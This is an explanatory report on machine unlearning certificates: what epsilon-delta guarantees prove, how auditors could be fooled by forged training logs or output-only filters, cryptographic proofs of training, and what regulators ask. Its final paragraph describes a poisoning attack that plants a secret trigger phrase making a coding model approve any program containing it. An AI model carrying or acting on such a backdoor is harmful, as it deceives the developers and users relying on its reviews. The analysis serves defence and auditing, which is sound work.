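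This affects the most common empirical methods for language models. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation start from the finished model and update it using the forget set, usually without information about earlier stages. They may still come close to the retrained model in practice, and the example doesn't show how large the error would be in a real network. But no choice of step size or number of steps can make such a method correct for every training history.

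The problem doesn't affect methods that keep the relevant history. Full retraining can repeat the stages in their original order, sharded retraining returns to a saved checkpoint, and the replay system in *Unlearning at Scale* logs the order of the training examples. The certified methods for linear classifiers avoid the problem because their loss has the same minimum whatever order the records came in. The noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues works from any starting point, but it uses a looser reference model, so its certificate doesn't guarantee a match with either developer's retrained model.

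Similar distinctions exist for ordinary data structures. A sorted list of names looks the same whatever order people joined in and whoever has left. Many hash tables, a faster way to store such a list, mark the place of a deleted entry, so their stored form reveals something about the past. Computer scientists call a structure history-independent if its stored form reveals nothing beyond its current contents. The retroactive algorithms that Kaplan and colleagues build on can instead depend on the order of events. When someone removes an operation from the middle of the history, every later answer must match what the revised history would have produced. A model trained in stages needs this second approach, so the definition of retraining should include the order of the remaining stages.

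Even then, the developer has to decide which training stages to repeat. Suppose the 60 hazardous documents made a model more willing to explain how to produce toxins, and the developer added a stage of safety training to correct this. Without the documents, the developer might never have added that stage, so the reference model could be trained with or without it. Neither version would have been trained on the 60 documents, but the two may behave quite differently when a user asks about toxins. A certificate is meaningful only if it specifies which version is the reference.

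## What can an auditor or regulator conclude from an unlearning certificate?

Even a certificate that specifies its reference precisely is only a theorem about a procedure. It applies to a company's model if the company ran that procedure on the right data and then deployed the result. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the certificate of Guo and colleagues limits a record's influence but doesn't guarantee that the company ran the algorithm correctly. A company might skip the deletion to save computation or to keep its model accurate. An auditor therefore needs evidence of what the company did, and the finished model provides little of it.

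### One model is weak evidence

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor inspects a model and decides whether the company retrained it or only adjusted the old one. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models. Under the epsilon-delta inequality, it can then flag at most a fraction 0.05 · e^ε + δ of adjusted models. Ignoring δ, that is about 5.5% for ε = 0.1 and 13.6% for ε = 1.

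This makes inadequate deletion hard to detect. If a regulator demands ε = 0.1 and the company only achieves ε = 1, an inspection of this kind misses the violation at least 86% of the time. In the enforcement model from *Governing AI Forgetting*, a company that gets caught pays a fine and must unlearn again to the required level. With such a low chance of detection, the fine would have to be large to deter violations.

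After a perfect deletion, an auditor cannot tell from the model that anything was deleted, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, most obviously a record of the training.

### Forged training logs

A company can log the batch of records used at each training step and the parameters before and after it. An auditor can repeat any step from the log and check that it produces the next set of parameters. If the deleted record appears in none of the batches and every step passes this check, the company seems to have trained without it.

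*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a company could fake a training log. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each training step moves it toward the average of the batch. A batch containing 3 and 7 has the same average as one containing 4 and 6, so both cause the same update. If someone asks to delete the 3, the company can write 4 and 6 into the log instead and leave the model as it is. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

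In a neural network, the forged batch has to reproduce the update to every parameter at once. Large batches make this easier. Write *g* for the average update over a batch of *b* random records, μ for the average over all possible records, and σ² for the total variance of a single record's update. Then

Pr[distance between *g* and μ ≥ *t*] ≤ σ² / (*b* · *t*²).

As *b* grows, nearly all batches give updates close to μ, and therefore close to each other. To forge a step, the company draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose result is closest to the logged result. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step landed about 10^-6 from the logged parameters. Even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10^-4.

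"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's parameters nor its training log can prove unlearning, because both could have come from training with or without the deleted data. The only claim a company can have audited is that it used a particular algorithm. The paper therefore rejects definitions that call a model unlearned if its parameters are close to those of a retrained one.

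The epsilon-delta guarantee still holds despite the objection, because it compares how probable each model is under two procedures, not just whether both could produce it. Forging also can't serve as the reference procedure, which must never receive the deleted record, because the forger chooses each replacement batch by comparing it with an update that the record helped to produce. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but want them combined with a check that the company ran the certified algorithm.

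Baluta and colleagues dispute how well forging works. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of records could have produced exactly the same step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on the saved parameters. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two groups disagree because they define forging differently: Thudi and colleagues allow a small error, while Baluta and colleagues allow none. The small errors also grow as training continues, until the final models differ noticeably. Baluta (2023) presented the test as a way for courts to settle whether a company trained on an artist's work.

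An auditor can insist on zero error only when rerunning the steps on the company's original hardware and software. Computers round numbers, and graphics cards may add them in a different order each time, so even an honest company can't always repeat its own steps exactly. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these rounding errors for the same type of digit network, again with batches of 1,000. They were around 10^-8 on the same type of card and 10^-7 on a different one. The errors in the forged steps of Thudi and colleagues are ten to a hundred times larger, too large to pass as rounding.

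If the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest training in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Replacing a single record in a large batch was sometimes much easier, especially if the model already predicted that record well, because such a record hardly changes the parameters. But a forger has to replace the record in every pass through the data, including the early ones, when records cause large updates that are difficult to imitate.

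Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed auditor can detect the existing attacks. The margin was smallest with bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language models, where the error from replacing one record in a hundred was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in honest training. Their largest network had under six million parameters, so the result may not hold for large language models. Setting the tolerance is also difficult, because an auditor who allows only the error seen on their own graphics card may reject an honest log from a different one.

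Better forgeries may be possible in principle. Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many batches can give exactly the same update, but most contain impossible records, such as images with pixel values outside the permitted range. They suspect that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this for linear regression and one-layer networks, where only a small set of data points could replace a given record.

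Checking individual training steps does not help when the retain set contains an exact copy of the deleted document. The copy produces the same update as the original, so the company can swap one for the other in the log without any error. Retraining would still differ from the old run, because the model would train on one fewer copy, but these checks cannot reveal that.

### A proof that the procedure ran

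Eisenhofer and colleagues replace the log with a cryptographic proof. The company hashes its training data, its list of deleted records and its model, and publishes the hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. The company then publishes a short proof that the agreed algorithm turns the hashed data into the hashed model, which users can check without seeing the data or the model.

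When someone asks for a deletion, the company adds the record to a list of deleted records, updates the model and proves that it did both correctly. The person receives a separate proof that their record is on the list. Every proof of further training must also show that no record on the list has returned to the training data. If the random seed is part of the agreed settings, the seed and the data together determine every batch, so the company can't pick convenient batches as a forger would.

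With a valid proof, a company could still train on text it has deleted. The system recognises a record by its identifier and content together, so the company could let a fake user upload the same text under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this case out, noting that a fake user is hard to tell apart from an honest one who happens to have the same data. The 40 hazardous documents that the developer missed would have their own identifiers, so the proof for the other 60 would still be valid. The system also doesn't establish which model answers users' questions. A company could prove that it built a clean model and keep the old one in service, unless it also proves which model produced each answer.

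The proof covers whatever procedure the parties agreed on, even a poor one. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented retraining and two shortcuts. One subtracts the updates the company logged for the deleted record, and the other uses gradient ascent. Neither shortcut has an epsilon-delta guarantee, so a proof for either establishes only that the company followed a heuristic. An auditor who wants to know that a record's influence is small needs both the theorem about the algorithm and the proof that the company ran it.

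Combining the two requires care with the noise that certified methods add. If the seed that generates the noise is public, anyone who has the model can subtract the noise. But a company that chooses the seed in secret can try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. The parties would need a seed that the company can't choose and outsiders don't know.

The other obstacle is the computation that proofs require. On a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, a proof for a linear regression with 100 records and ten features took four and a half minutes to produce and more than a minute and a half to check. A proof for a neural network with four hidden neurons took 24 minutes to produce and almost seven to check. Proofs for the shortcuts required less computation than proofs for retraining, which gives a company a reason to prefer procedures with weaker guarantees.

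*zkUnlearner* (2025), a later framework, also addresses forging, which it defines as finding a batch that contains no deleted data but produces an update close to the original. Thudi and colleagues had warned that proofs of computation alone don't solve this problem, because a company could prepare suitable records in advance and prove that it trained on them. The auditor therefore also has to know where the training data came from.

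### Comparing many models

An auditor who can rerun the company's procedure can test many models instead of relying on one. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) compare two collections of image classifiers. They train the first collection on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each model, then retrain the second without the forget set. They then record each model's margin on a chosen image, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. If the unlearning method works, the margins should have the same distribution in both collections.

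Their score for an image *x*, called KLoM, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions, a standard measure that is zero if they are identical:

KLoM(*x*) = D_KL(margins of retrained models on *x*, margins of unlearned models on *x*).

If both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation *s* and their centres are *d* apart, the score is *d*²/(2*s*²). Suppose the retrained models have an average margin of 2.0 on a deleted image, the unlearned models have 2.5, and *s* is 1. The score is then 0.125. Two models, one from each collection, could easily differ by 0.5 by chance. With 100 models in each collection, chance typically shifts the difference between the averages by only about 0.14, so a gap of 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

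Georgiev and colleagues calculate the score separately for images from the forget set, the retain set and a set that no model trained on, and report the 95th percentile for each. An average over all the images could hide failures, because methods such as gradient ascent change the model too much on some deleted images and too little on others. An older test, U-LiRA, checks only whether an attacker can tell deleted images from images the model never trained on. A classifier that answers at random passes U-LiRA because it treats both kinds of image alike, but it fails the comparison with retrained models, which don't answer at random.

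This experiment comes closer than any other to testing the epsilon-delta definition, but Georgiev and colleagues stress that it tests only the definition's consequences. It compares outputs for chosen images and forget sets, whereas the guarantee covers every property of the parameters. Experiments also can't feasibly rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that a procedure fails less than once in 100,000 runs, an auditor would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. A δ of 10^-5 therefore has to be established by a proof, which applies only to models that meet its assumptions.

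Even a hundred retrainings are too many for a large language model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that the company instead compare the model before and after deletion. For each answer, the company takes the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to each token, subtracts the same quantity for the unlearned model, and averages over the tokens. This gap is evidence of deletion if it is usually larger for deleted data than for retained data. Tiwary and colleagues examined eleven unlearning methods for language models and found none that offered this evidence while also forgetting well, keeping the model's other abilities and not revealing what was deleted.

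A large gap is poor evidence of removal, though. Even perfect retraining leaves almost no gap if the retain set predicts a deleted text well, as with the stock-option bulletins written from one template. A company can also produce the gap deliberately. Tiwary and colleagues train the model until its average gap on the deleted answers reaches 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. In their complete system, the original model still drafts the answers, with everything it learned from the deleted data, and a filter rejects drafts with a large gap. This can be a reasonable way to suppress a text, but it would not satisfy a guarantee that covers the company's whole stored state.

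Tests that check only a model's answers are easier still to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) passed such tests about 97% of the time without changing how an image classifier processes images internally. In one version, the system recognises each deleted image and returns the answer it gave for a similar image it was never trained on.

### Imitating a model that never saw the data

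A company might object that matching a retrained model's outputs on every kind of question is enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero, so that, judged by its outputs, it had forgotten Korean.

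When both models were then fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The imitator must have kept much of what it was supposed to forget in its parameters, where comparing outputs couldn't detect it.

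These models are small, and half of the language data was in the forget set, so the experiment doesn't show how much information from 60 documents would remain after unlearning. But it casts doubt on a promising family of methods. Georgiev and colleagues get their best scores by predicting what a retrained model would output and fine-tuning the original model to match, which is the kind of training that left Korean recoverable.

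The result is compatible with the (ε, δ) guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the parameters. It therefore covers any set of models, including the set that reaches a certain score in Korean after 500 steps of a given fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning uses the deleted texts. If retrained models almost never reach that score, a certified model can't reach it often either. Lee and colleagues' imitator relearned far faster than the oracle, so it could not have had a valid certificate with a small ε and δ. A certificate of closeness in outputs alone would not have excluded the imitator.

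The guarantee only means that a certified model has no head start over the oracle in learning Korean. Both models can still learn it with enough training.

Lee and colleagues found a remedy that separates the two goals of unlearning even more clearly. When they trained a new network from random parameters to imitate the oracle, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This also worked, in some cases almost as well, when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model instead of the oracle. To save computation, they can start from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

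starting parameters = (1 − α) · unlearned parameters + α · β · random noise,

where β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as the unlearned model itself, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

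This is a good result for a developer who wants to remove a capability, but it gives no guarantee to a person who wants their records removed from the model, because some of the records' influence may have reached the student through the teacher's outputs.

### What authorities ask

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries. The authorities assess this case by case and must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

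A deletion certificate is only limited evidence about whether a model reveals personal data. It covers only the people on the deletion list, so the model may still output the address of someone who never requested deletion. Even for a person on the list, the certificate helps only to the extent that the remaining records don't contain or predict their data. Training the whole model with strong differential privacy would be more relevant evidence, because it limits the influence of every record. Trying to extract personal data from the model would test for leaks directly.

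The Board also considered models that a company built with unlawfully processed data. Authorities may fine the company or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A certificate could matter more here, because a company that can show it has removed the influence of the unlawful records can argue that destroying the model would be excessive.

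That argument is weaker under an order like the Federal Trade Commission's against Everalbum, which also covered models developed only partly with users' biometric information. Suppose the company had adjusted its old face-recognition model with a Newton step and obtained a certificate at ε = 0.1. The new model would be nearly indistinguishable in distribution from a retrained one, but the order depends on how a model was developed, and on a plain reading the company would still have developed this one partly with the users' photographs. A model retrained from scratch on other data would not have this problem.

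Rules on hazardous capabilities focus instead on what a model can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They have to test this with realistic effort, so that a model doesn't pass merely because the testers prompted it badly. They can filter the training data as a safety measure, but they still have to test whether the model is safe enough. A certificate for the 60 documents would record one step the developer took, but it wouldn't show whether the model can still explain how to make the toxin.

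### Which claims a certificate supports

A company may make any of the following four claims after a deletion, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Does a certificate support it? | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company dropped the listed records. | No, the theorem assumes it. | A log that the auditor can replay or a cryptographic proof, a search for copies added later, and evidence of which model is in service |
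| The records have little influence on the model. | Yes, within ε and δ and relative to the stated reference model. | A check that the theorem's assumptions hold for this model, and that the company ran the procedure with properly random noise |
| Nobody can extract the deleted text. | Only if retrained models can't produce it. | A search for copies and near-copies in the retain set and the base model's data, and extraction attempts on the released model |
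| The model lacks the capability. | Only if retrained models lack it. | Tests by experts, including tests with relevant documents in the prompt and after further training |

Certificates are most useful for the second claim, which may be all that matters to a person who withdraws consent. A test can check for the effects the tester thinks of, but the inequality covers every property of the model. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker sees only the model after deletion and the requests didn't depend on earlier models. *Forget Unlearning*, by Chourasia and Shah, shows that even retraining may fail when requests do depend on earlier models.

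A certificate is even more useful when the data to be removed are corrupted. Suppose an attacker has planted documents that teach a coding model to approve any program containing a certain secret phrase. The developer finds the documents by tracing the attacker's account, but doesn't know which of their many odd phrases, or which combination of them, is the trigger, and can't test every combination. With a certificate, the developer doesn't need to know. If models retrained without the documents wrongly approve such a program 0.1% of the time, the certified model does so at most 0.28% of the time at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, whatever the phrase is. The certified model also keeps its legitimate skills, since the retrained model has them too. The protection depends on the developer having found all the documents that teach the trigger.
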